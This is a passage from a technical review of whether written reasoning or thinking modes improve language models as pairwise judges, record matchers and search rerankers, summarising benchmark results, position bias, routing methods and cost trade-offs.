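| GPT-4o | 98.4 | 99.0 |

All the scores in the table are for prompts without examples. GPT-5.2 Pro, which used a medium level of reasoning, did no better than the much older GPT-4o. Smith and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro on only 800 pairs, which gives its accuracy a standard error of about half a point, so the two models may be equally good. GPT-4o already scored 99% F1, so reasoning could hardly improve the result.

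The comparison provides little evidence about thinking modes, because it tests no model with thinking both on and off. The default prompt also asks for the answer before the explanation, so the visible explanation could not have influenced the answer. The DeepSeek model had been trained to reason at length, but the researchers' software forced its output into a fixed format and limited it to 512 tokens, which left little room to reason. An automatic optimiser wrote a revised prompt for this model that puts the reasoning first. F1 rose from 97.8% to 98.2%, but the instructions and the test sample also changed.

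High F1 scores are also easier to reach here than on most matching datasets. About 77% of the pairs are matches, so a program that labeled every pair a match would have an F1 of 87%. A third of all pairs are matches that the database created automatically when analysts merged two related records. If GPT-4o got all of those right, its F1 on the remaining pairs would still be about 98%.

False positive rates differed in ways that F1 scores don't show. The rate was about 62% for the rule-based program, 6% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 4% for GPT-4o, and 3% for Claude Opus 4.5, which also missed 8% of the true matches. Smith and colleagues found that language models made most of their errors on names written in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and on trivial discrepancies, such as a date off by one. Longer deliberation might help with the discrepancies if the model used it to consider whether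 a date was a typo. It could equally give the model more time to find reasons to reject a true match.

### Structured steps compared with free reasoning

Most of these experiments compare structured steps with a direct answer, not with free reasoning, so they can't show which kind of reasoning is better. The exception is the 2023 clone study, which tested both kinds on the same pairs. GPT-4 found about 84% of clones when it described each program separately and about 86% when it reasoned freely, but describing the programs separately cut its false positive rate from about 8% to 3%. That favours the structured approach, particularly for users who need to avoid false alarms.

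Whether a structure helps probably depends on what it makes the model write down. A description of what each program does can show that two different-looking pieces of code have the same purpose. But it could easily omit the single reversed condition that may separate two programs in CETBench. GPT-4o's free reasoning already tended to miss such details, and summarizing each program's purpose might make this worse. None of these studies tested separate descriptions on pairs with a deliberately inserted bug. Comparing records field by field is less likely to leave out details such as the identity numbers of the two Khalid Mehmoods.

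Some structures push the model towards a wrong answer. The record-matching study also tested a debate, in which the model argued that two records matched, argued that they did not, and then judged which argument was more convincing. On the DBLP-ACM citations, F1 was 0.949 with a direct answer and 0.835 with the debate. A debate always produces a case for the wrong verdict, even when the right one is obvious, and the experiments with other models' reasoning showed that persuasive text can mislead a judge.

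Telling a model what to look for works only if the advice is specific enough. After o3-mini overlooked the missing commands in the CUDA programs, Li and colleagues hinted that commands of that kind had been removed. The model then rejected both pairs and correctly explained the fault. Oza and colleagues gave GPT-4o a more general aid, a list of all seven types of edit with harmless and harmful examples of each. Its accuracy on edited pairs fell from 85.7% to 81.6% when it answered directly, and the list did not help when it reasoned first. The hint identified the fault in the CUDA pairs, whereas GPT-4o still had to find the edit and work out whether it mattered.

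## Judges of two answers with thinking switched on and off

The benchmarks of programs and records compared prompts or different models, so they could not isolate what one model gains from its own thinking mode. Researchers have tested this more directly on preferences, where a judge model reads a user's prompt with two candidate answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The correct verdict, or preference label, comes from human raters, a stronger model or a check of which answer is right. AI developers use such judges to compare models and to provide the reward signal when training new ones.

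### Position bias

Language models often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured this position bias by generating two similar answers to each question and showing them to judges in both orders. Most of the judges favoured the first answer. Newer models can favour the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and was more evenly split, choosing the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

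According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, because the judge has little else to go on. This bias can dominate a test result. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs. The model was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order, 42.3% in the other, and only 32.3% in both. A test in a single order could have made the judge look either fairly good or worse than chance.

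The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. Researchers can also average the accuracy over the two orders, or count the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. The choice affects the score, since a judge that always picks the second answer gets 50% with averaging and zero when both verdicts must be right.

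Reasoning does not reliably remove the bias caused by answer order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judgements of answer pairs shown in both orders, with and without reasoning. Removing the reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference between the orders, even where it raised the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so reasoning had made extreme reversals more common.

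### What the switch holds fixed

Switching one model's thinking mode on and off keeps its weights the same, so this test avoids the training difference that complicated the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with V3 on program pairs. It still has some weaknesses.

Training may have prepared the thinking and non-thinking modes unequally, so a large gap between them could partly reflect a weak non-thinking mode. The switch can also fail to work, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where Qwen3-1.7B often skipped its thinking text even with the mode on. Judges also seldom answer directly when thinking is off. In the two main studies below, the prompt still asks for a short explanation before the verdict. These studies therefore compare long reasoning with short reasoning, and the gains they report could be smaller or larger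 than the gain over a verdict with no explanation.

### Qwen3 judges on three benchmarks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used 620 pairs from JudgeBench, 2,985 from RewardBench and 1,763 from RewardBench 2. They also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so that comparison is between two separate models. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the ratio of tokens used with thinking to tokens used without it.

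| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 8.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B (two models) | 67.3 | 79.9 | 12.6 | 4.1 |

Thinking raised accuracy most on mathematics and coding, where it also used the fewest tokens per point gained. On safety and knowledge items, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The averages in the table therefore depend heavily on the mix of questions. Mathematics and coding make up 48% of the RewardBench pairs, 26% of JudgeBench and only 10% of RewardBench 2, while knowledge questions are half of JudgeBench. A company whose pairs mostly concern safety or factual recall can expect smaller gains than these averages.

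Zhang and colleagues also looked at how often the two modes agreed. When both give the same verdict, thinking only adds computation, so any benefit has to come from pairs on which they differ. The possible benefit was smaller for larger models because they were already more accurate without thinking.

The judging prompt told the models to ignore the order of the answers, but the study reports no test with the order swapped. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from comparing the answers better and how much from weaker position bias.

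### When thinking changed the verdict, and when it did not

Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found three patterns. In one, thinking helped when the judge had to verify something. For example, one JudgeBench problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, the judge chose answer B for its detailed explanation, although B had miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With thinking, the judge counted one factor from each of the seven multiples of 7 and a second from 49, for a total of eight, and chose A.

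Thinking was unnecessary when the difference between the two answers was obvious. For example, to explain why Mars looks red, one answer named iron oxide and the other named copper oxide. The judge picked the iron oxide answer with thinking on and with it off.

Thinking made judgments worse when it brought in irrelevant considerations. On a medical question about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork, the non-thinking judge correctly preferred answer B. The thinking judge criticised B for faults such as not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and chose A. It also judged B's selected option to be wrong, so irrelevant considerations were only part of the problem.

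With thinking off, the judge gave much the same reason for its choice in the mathematics and medical cases, that B's answer was more detailed. That reason led to the wrong verdict in the mathematics case and the right one in the medical case, so the medical case is weak evidence that the judge understood the question better without thinking. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples can't show how common each pattern is.

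### Smaller gains on legal answers

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of judges with thinking on and off, using 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The judges included newer and larger models. They judged every pair in both orders, and the paper averaged the results. For some judges, it also tested the effect of adding a reference answer to the prompt while thinking was on.

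| Accuracy (%) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3 | 83.0 | not reported |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 75.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1 | 74.9 | not reported |

Each score has a standard error of about one point, so most of the differences between the first two columns could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually improves performance, but their evidence fits an effect close to zero about as well. The gains also didn't follow a clear pattern by type of question. On legal analysis questions, thinking raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 2.5.

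Reference answers helped far more than thinking did. One question asks for the text of Article 22 of a Chinese law on family education. A judge that has not memorized the article can reason at length without recovering it, but a reference answer supplies it. This fits the weak results on knowledge items in the Qwen3 study. Disagreement over the labels also limits how much any judge can improve. When a second set of annotators judged a sample without seeing the first set's verdicts, the two sets agreed on 79% of pairs with ties included and 84% with ties excluded.

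The amount of thinking matters more when a judge can check the answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on 350 of its pairs at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. This comparison again changes only one setting of one model, although the lowest setting still includes some reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025) similarly found that thinking helped judges of answers about images more on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended writing.

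### Judges trained to reason

The Qwen3 models learned to think mainly by solving problems, not by judging answers. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to judge. The judge writes reasoning and a verdict, and if the verdict is right, it receives a reward that makes it more likely to write similar text.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair deliberately made worse. In one version, the judge earned a reward only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders. On JudgeBench, this training raised the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter model judged correctly in both orders from 32.3% to 45.4%. Its verdict still changed on 26% of pairs when the answers were swapped. A 70-billion-parameter version, trained on both orders but without the stricter reward,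 changed its verdict on 21%. For most versions, the reasoning settled at around 500 tokens during training. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a matched judge to answer directly, so their results show that this training works but not that the reasoning was necessary.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning judges with judges trained by the ordinary supervised method, on the same data and starting from the same models. On pairs with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached an F1 of 75.1%, against 68.0% for its supervised counterpart. The lead was larger in domains where more of the pairs required reasoning, although there were only five domains. Adding a small reward for reasoning beyond 120 tokens lowered F1 to 71.3%, so longer text was not the cause of the improvement. The two judges differed in training method as well as output, so the seven-point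 lead cannot all be attributed to reasoning.

Two studies from 2026 make closer comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B judges to match the preferences of gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give a one-token verdict, reconsider it in writing, and then give a final verdict. They tested several versions with and without the reconsideration. The two studies used different test pairs, so results in the table can be compared within a row but not between models.

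| Judge | Training as a judge | Verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | On gpt-oss-120b's preferences | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised, on verdicts | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | CAMEL's reinforcement learning | 76.8 | 82.9 |

In the 8B study, reasoning raised accuracy by about five percentage points both before and after training. After training, it cut the judge's error rate almost in half, from 10.0% to 5.2%. But the two judges were trained differently. The direct judge was trained only on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, while the reasoning judge was first trained to imitate that model's written reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning. The verdicts of gpt-oss-120b also served as the correct labels, which favours a judge trained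 to imitate its reasoning.

In a related task, scoring single answers, Liu and colleagues varied how much their reasoning judge wrote. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 79.9 when it wrote an average of 43 tokens, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. Increasing the average from 200 to 982 tokens therefore raised agreement by only about three points, compared with six for the increase from 43 to 200.

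CAMEL scored 76.8% on its first verdict alone and 82.9% with reasoning, which makes reasoning look more valuable than the rest of the table does. Its training rewarded only the final verdict, so the 76.8% comes from first verdicts that were not rewarded for being correct. The version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 79.2% without reconsidering. Compared with that, CAMEL's best result is a gain of 3.7 points rather than 6.1. After supervised training on verdicts, reconsidering added 0.4 points.

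*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to run code while they reason, and reports gains of up to 7.7% over other reasoning judges on pairwise comparisons. This result fits the earlier finding that executing a formal plan with software usually works better than working through it in text.

### Choosing which pairs deserve thinking

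If thinking helps on some pairs but not others, a system can try to predict where it will help. Zhang and colleagues call such a predictor a router. For each pair, it chooses between the thinking and non-thinking modes of the same judge to get as many correct verdicts as possible within a token budget.

A router trained on one mix of questions may meet a different mix in use. For Qwen3-4B, thinking used 11.2 times as many tokens as not thinking on one training dataset and 3.4 times as many on another. Their method, called RACER, therefore plans for bad cases:

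maximise over routers: min_q E_q[correct], subject to max_q E_q[cost] ≤ C

Here q is any distribution of pairs within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training data, and E_q is the average over q. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The unit of compute is one non-thinking judgement, so C = 4 allows four times that on average. The router must maximize its accuracy on the distribution where that accuracy is lowest, and stay within the compute limit on the distribution where it uses the most.

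Nobody can collect data from every possible q, so RACER approximates the worst case by reweighting the training pairs. For accuracy, pair i gets a weight proportional to exp((r̄ − r_i)/τ), where r_i is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average, and τ sets the strength. With τ = 1, a wrongly judged pair counts about 2.7 times as much as a correctly judged one. A similar formula gives pairs that use more tokens a larger weight in the token budget. Training then alternates between improving the router and adjusting a penalty on tokens, which rises when the router exceeds the budget. The router is a small neural network that takes numerical summaries of the prompt and the two answers as input.

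With the two Llama models, thinking on every pair gave 79.9% accuracy at a cost of 4.1. RACER, a router that chooses which pairs to judge with thinking, reached 80.4% at a cost of 2.5, while choosing pairs at random gave 75.0% at a cost of 2.9. A router can be more accurate than thinking on every pair because it switches thinking off for some of the pairs where thinking would turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

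On the Qwen3 models, with a budget of 4, RACER beat the best of three existing routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. At 4B, the runner-up used the same amount of the budget, so the 1.1-point lead came from better choices. At 8B, RACER used 3.9 and the runner-up 3.4, which may explain part of its lead. These benchmark tests switched off the protection against shifts in budget use, so they evaluate only half of the robust design. In a separate test, where new pairs used more of the budget than the training pairs, the version with this protection consistently stayed within budget but lost some accuracy.

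Zhang and colleagues prompted the Qwen3 judges to output whether they needed thinking for each pair. This did not work, because the judges output "yes" for at least 99.5% of pairs.

The judge's confidence is a more useful signal. CAMEL computes the gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" in its first verdict and reconsiders only if the gap is below 5, meaning the leading label has a probability under about 99.3%. This rule gave an average accuracy of 81.1% and kept about 70% of the gain from always reconsidering. It needs no separate router, but a small gap indicates only that the first verdict may be wrong, not that more reasoning would correct it. RACER learns from examples where both modes have given a verdict, so it can in principle learn when more reasoning would correct the verdict.

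### What an error has to cost

Suppose a company has a million pairs to judge. A direct verdict takes 5 output tokens and a reasoned one takes 500. The prices below assume an illustrative rate of $10 per million output tokens.

| Policy | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers for all | 5 million | $50 |
| Direct answers for all, plus reasoning for the least certain 20% | 105 million | $1,050 |
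| Reasoning for all | 500 million | $5,000 |

Reasoning pays for itself on a group of pairs when

g × L > t × c

where g is the gain in accuracy, L the cost of one error, t the number of extra tokens per pair and c the price of a token. With 495 extra tokens, t × c is about half a cent. If reasoning raises accuracy by five points, as it did for Qwen3-8B, it is worth buying when an error costs more than about 10 cents. With Claude Opus 4.7's gain of 0.7 points on legal answers, an error would have to cost about 74 cents. If reasoning lowers accuracy, no error is expensive enough to justify it.

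The condition applies separately to each group of pairs. If reasoning adds 10 points of accuracy on the least certain 20% of pairs and half a point on the rest, then reasoning about the uncertain group prevents 20,000 errors for $1,000, or 5 cents each. Reasoning about the other 800,000 pairs prevents 4,000 more for another $4,000, or $1 each. A company that loses 50 cents per error should pay for reasoning only on the uncertain group, even though reasoning about every pair would look worthwhile at an average of about 21 cents per error prevented. When one kind of error is more expensive than the other, as with a false match in a sanctions check, L has to reflect which kind reasoning prevents.

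Comparing only output tokens also overstates the difference in total cost, because the judge has to process the prompt and both answers either way. If the input is 1,000 tokens at a fifth of the output price, it costs as much as 200 output tokens. Reasoning then costs 3.4 times as much as a direct answer, even though it uses 100 times as many output tokens. For a 4B Qwen3 judge, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) puts the total computation with thinking at only 1.82 times that without it. The break-even condition stays the same, since it counts only the extra cost. But checking for position bias costs more than the price of the added output, because a second direct verdict with the answers swapped adds only 5 output tokens but requires the judge to process the whole input again.

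## Training experiments with and without reasoning text

Training two copies of one base model on the same pairs with the same labels is a stricter test than the previous section's comparisons of trained judges. One copy learns to output only the label, and the other learns to write reasoning first. Any gap between them comes from the reasoning, either because learning to write it changed the model or because the verdict depends on what the model has written.

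Most experiments of this kind train rerankers, because a suitable dataset is public. For *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning and a verdict for about 635,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages. For the query "do snow leopards change color", one passage explains that their fur varies from grey to tan. R1 wrote that this probably describes differences between animals, not a change over time, and marked it not relevant. Weller and colleagues kept about 386,000 pairs after discarding those whose labels looked unreliable, for example because R1 disagreed with them.

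### The same pairs, with and without reasoning

Jedidi and colleagues used this dataset to train Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The direct version of each model learned from the query, the passage and the label. The reasoning version also learned to write R1's reasoning before the label. To test a model, the researchers took the top 100 passages from a keyword search, had the model score each one separately with R, and sorted them by score.

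They measured the result with NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top. Each of the first ten passages earns its relevance grade, discounted by its position:

DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1)

Here g_i is the grade that human raters gave the passage in position i. A passage counts in full in first place, 63% in second, 50% in third and 29% in tenth. Dividing the sum by its value for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1, which papers usually multiply by 100. The score depends only on the passages' order, so a model can score 100 even if every R is below 0.5.

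| Size | MS MARCO, direct | MS MARCO, reasoning | MS MARCO, reasoning disabled | BRIGHT, direct | BRIGHT, reasoning | BRIGHT, reasoning disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

On MS MARCO, the direct model led by 5.3, 3.7 and 5.0 points at the smallest, middle and largest sizes (calculated before rounding). It led on all five test sets at every size.

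BRIGHT should suit reasoning better, because its relevant passages may share few words with the query. In one example from *ERank* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the query is how many guests a party needs to guarantee that four all know each other or four are all strangers, and the relevant passage states Ramsey's theorem. The direct model still led on average, by 3.4 points at 1.5B, 1.0 at 3B and 3.2 at 7B. The reasoning model did better on four of the twelve subjects at 1.5B, six at 3B, and only competition mathematics at 7B.

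The BRIGHT results for the 1.5B and 3B rerankers deserve little weight. The rerankers started from a keyword search ranking that already scored 27.0, and the search had used queries that GPT-4 expanded with reasoning the rerankers did not see. All the 1.5B and 3B rerankers lowered that score. At 7B, the direct model raised it by four points and the reasoning model by less than one.

In a second test, Jedidi and colleagues disabled reasoning in the models that had learned to reason by filling the thinking block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so that the model went straight to its verdict. If these models needed their reasoning, their scores should have fallen. The 1.5B model's score on BRIGHT did fall, by four points, but the 7B model's rose from 27.8 to 30.8, almost level with the direct model, and the MS MARCO scores rose slightly at every size.

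Together, the two tests help show where the loss comes from. For the 7B model on BRIGHT, disabling the reasoning recovered 3.0 of the 3.2 points lost, so nearly all the harm came from writing the text before the verdict. On MS MARCO, it recovered only 1.4 of the 5.0 points lost. The rest may come from training, since a model that learns mostly to imitate long explanations gets less practice at predicting the label. Some could also come from the artificial thought, which the model never saw in training.

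### How a better classifier can rank worse

Jedidi and colleagues also tested the 7B models as plain classifiers, using the usual threshold of 0.5 and counting only the top grades as relevant. With its reasoning disabled, the reasoning model ranked better but, puzzlingly, classified worse on four of the five MS MARCO test sets. The table averages F1 over the five sets. The last column covers only DL19, the 2019 test set.

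| 7B version | F1, MS MARCO | NDCG@10, MS MARCO | NDCG@10, BRIGHT | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 63.2 | 62.4 | 31.0 | 11.4% |
| Reasoning | 60.1 | 57.4 | 27.8 | almost none |
| Reasoning disabled | 58.4 | 58.8 | 30.8 | 21.4% |
| Reasoning, average of 8 samples | 61.0 | 59.2 | 30.7 | 20% |

The scores in the last column may explain this. The direct model and the reasoning model both gave about 70% of passages a score below 0.1. The direct model spread the rest across middle and high scores, but the reasoning model scored nearly all of them above 0.9 (29.0% of all passages). The reasoning model therefore gave partly relevant passages about the same score as perfectly relevant ones.

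Suppose a query has one fully relevant passage (grade 3), one partly relevant passage (grade 1) and two irrelevant ones. A reasoning model might score them 0.998, 0.999, 0.002 and 0.001. With a cutoff of 0.5, it misclassifies only the partly relevant passage, but it ranks that passage first, so NDCG is 80. With the reasoning disabled, the scores might be 0.95, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10. Two passages are then wrongly above the cutoff, but the order is correct, so NDCG is 100.

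A real case shows how intermediate scores disappear. For a query about how to help a jammed finger, one passage compared jammed and broken fingers and mentioned in passing that a splint can treat both. The reasoning model wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant" but left out icing and elevation. It then had to choose between true and false, and it answered "true", with R at 0.999. The direct model scored the same passage 0.374, and the reasoning model scored it 0.810 with reasoning disabled.

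Averaging R over eight reasoning texts restored some of the intermediate scores, because the texts sometimes reached different conclusions. The average estimates P(y | x) from the earlier formula, instead of the probability after one particular text. Averaging raised NDCG by 1.8 points on MS MARCO and 2.9 on BRIGHT, but the direct model still did better with a small fraction of the compute.

Polarized scores cannot fully explain why the reasoning model ranks passages worse than the direct model. With its reasoning disabled, it gave almost twice as many intermediate scores as the direct model and still ranked MS MARCO passages worse. Intermediate scores help only if they match how relevant the passages are. The score counts come from a single test set with 43 queries.

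### The case for reasoning rerankers

Weller and colleagues had reached a much more favourable view with the same training data. Their 7B reasoning model, Rank1, scored 27.5 on BRIGHT, while RankLLaMA, a direct reranker of the same size, scored 13.9. On NevIR, a test of queries and passages that depend on negation, Rank1-7B ranked 65.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 50.6% for the best direct reranker. Rank1 also followed instructions in Persian, Chinese and Russian better than direct rerankers did, although all its reasoning data was in English.

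But RankLLaMA and Rank1 had different base models and training pairs. When Jedidi and colleagues matched both, their 7B direct model scored 31.0 on BRIGHT, higher than the 32B version of Rank1 (29.4). So most of Rank1's lead over RankLLaMA probably came from its base model or its data. The negation and instruction results are harder to attribute to these differences, because Jedidi and colleagues did not run those tests on their direct model.

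Weller and colleagues also argue that older benchmarks score reasoning models too low. Raters judged only some of the passages in DL19, and the usual scoring counts the others as irrelevant. About 18% of the passages that Rank1-32B placed in its top ten were unjudged, compared with 4% for RankLLaMA. The researchers labelled the unjudged passages and rechecked those that had counted as errors. Rank1-7B's score then rose from 66.1 to 78.6, while RankLLaMA-7B's rose from 76.2 to 76.9.

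This could account for part of the direct model's lead on MS MARCO, since Jedidi and colleagues used the original labels. The problem may be smaller in their test because their candidates came from keyword search, while Rank1's came from a newer neural search model. Keyword search is an old method, so the 2019 raters were more likely to have seen its results. Relabelling both models' top passages would settle the question.

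Written reasoning also lets a person check why a passage ranked highly. But when Weller and colleagues forced Rank1 to write longer reasoning, its ranking performance fell on average.

Later rerankers were mostly trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In *Rank-R1*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason over a query and several candidate passages before ranking them. According to *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), the successors differ mainly in what they are rewarded for. Rank-R1 is rewarded for identifying the best passage, so its training data doesn't need to include written reasoning. Other systems are also rewarded for accurate scores, a correct format or the order of the whole list. Most of this work compares a new reasoning model with older models, so it doesn't show how a direct model would have done with the same training.

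### Repairing the scores

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, repeated the matched comparison with Qwen3 models and the same 386,000 pairs. The direct models beat the reasoning models on BRIGHT by 9.0 points at 4B and 6.1 at 8B, and by four to five points on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields. The reasoning models were again better classifiers by one measure, average accuracy on the two labels. On samples with 100 relevant passages for every 200 irrelevant ones, reasoning raised the 8B model's average from 62.7% to 67.5%.

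On MS MARCO passages, reasoning raised the 8B model's recall from 25.5% to 35.9%, but also raised its false positive rate from 5.8% to 14.5%, which matters in search. In a list of 100 candidates of which five are relevant, the model would find an average of about 0.5 more relevant passages and wrongly accept about eight more irrelevant ones.

Lu and colleagues also trained models that read all the candidates together and write out an order. These models have no score R to polarize, and the direct versions led by only 0.4 to 1.7 points on BRIGHT. The smaller gap is consistent with much of the damage occurring in the scores, although the training data also differed. This task did not need long reasoning either. Reinforcement learning cut the 8B model's average reasoning from 398 tokens to 172 and improved its rankings, and *Stop Overthinking* (2026) also found little benefit from longer reasoning.

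The most systematic attempt at repair is by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*. They found that direct models still generally ranked better at sizes up to 32B, and that the gap also appeared in a Llama model. They then tried three remedies, each aimed at a different suspected cause:

- Reinforcement learning, with most of the reward for the correct label, to make the reasoning model a better classifier.
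- Grades from 0 to 4 alongside the yes-or-no label, to restore intermediate scores. The final score gives equal weight to the expected grade and to R.
- A separate scorer that reads the query, the passage and the finished reasoning, so that one model no longer has to write and score in the same pass.

The table gives NDCG@10 on two MS MARCO test sets, from 2019 and 2020.

| Version of Qwen3 | 8B, DL19 | 8B, DL20 | 14B, DL19 | 14B, DL20 |
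|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.2 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning learned from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| R1 reasoning and reinforcement learning | 70.3 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| R1 reasoning and a separate scorer | 67.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning learned from Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 57.3 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemini reasoning and grades | 68.9 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 66.1 |
| Direct, with grades | 73.3 | 69.3 | 73.3 | 69.4 |

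Reinforcement learning worked best with R1's reasoning. Across three model sizes and three benchmarks, models trained this way classified at least as accurately as the direct models in eight of nine comparisons, but they still ranked worse in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, since the 14B direct model's DL19 scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three training runs. The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence that these models rank worse than the size of the gaps is.

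Chen and colleagues conclude that grades improved both the reasoning and direct models without narrowing the gap between them, but in their table the gap shrank in all four columns. For the 8B model on DL20, grades cut the direct model's lead from 11.8 points to 2.0. On DL19, the 14B reasoning model with grades beat the direct model without them. The direct model with grades was still the best in every column.

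They suggest that a general limit explains these results. A model's internal activations can represent fine differences in relevance, but a written explanation preserves only some of them, and a score that depends on the explanation loses the rest. This would explain why reasoning can make the ranking worse without hurting classification. The argument falls short of a proof because the verdict also depends on the original query and passage, so the model could in principle recover what the explanation left out. This may be why they call the argument heuristic.

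Cai and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for a whole number from 0 to 10 and multiplied the number by its probability, so an 8 with probability 0.9 scores 7.2. Without further training, switching from a yes-or-no prompt to this score raised NDCG from 20.8 to 23.2 on BRIGHT and from 60.9 to 66.1 on MS MARCO. They then trained smaller models with a reward that depended on where each score would rank its candidate among the others for the same query.

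The resulting 4B model, ERank, scored 22.7 on BRIGHT, and Rank1-7B scored 18.2 in the same test. This suggests that better-designed scores can improve a reasoning reranker. But Cai and colleagues did not train a direct model on the same data, so the result doesn't show whether writing out the reasoning helped. Lu and colleagues trained a 4B direct model from the same Qwen3 family using only yes-or-no labels, and it scored 25.5 on BRIGHT, although small differences in set-up make this comparison rough.

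*Re³Rank* (Yan and Murawaki, November 2026) scores candidates without using a verdict token. One part of the system writes reasoning about the question and all the candidates. Another part measures how much attention selected components of the network give each candidate while processing that reasoning, and uses the amount as a continuous score. The 4B version beat the strongest of 11 other rerankers by an average of 3.11 points over nine benchmarks. The system ranks whole lists, so the result does not carry over directly to pair judgements, but it suggests that reasoning text may contain useful ranking information that a final "true" or "false" does not show.

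### Reasoning as a training signal only

If reasoning text contains useful information but hurts accuracy when it comes before the label, a model could learn from the reasoning in training without having to write it in use. The simplest way is to train on examples that put the label first and the reasoning after it, so that a user can stop the model as soon as the label appears.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) compared this with reason-first training in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's output. The researchers gave Mistral-7B questions with their correct answers, asked it to explain each answer, and trained three small models on the explanations. They tested these models on three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, not on pair judgements. The table gives average accuracy over the three sets.

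| Small model | Labels only | Explanation before label | Explanation after label | Shuffled words before label | Shuffled words after label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 34.5 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 27.2 | 71.6 |

Explanations helped whether they came before or after the label, but they helped more after it for all three models and on all three datasets. The models that gave the label first must have gained from training on the explanations rather than from reasoning during the test.

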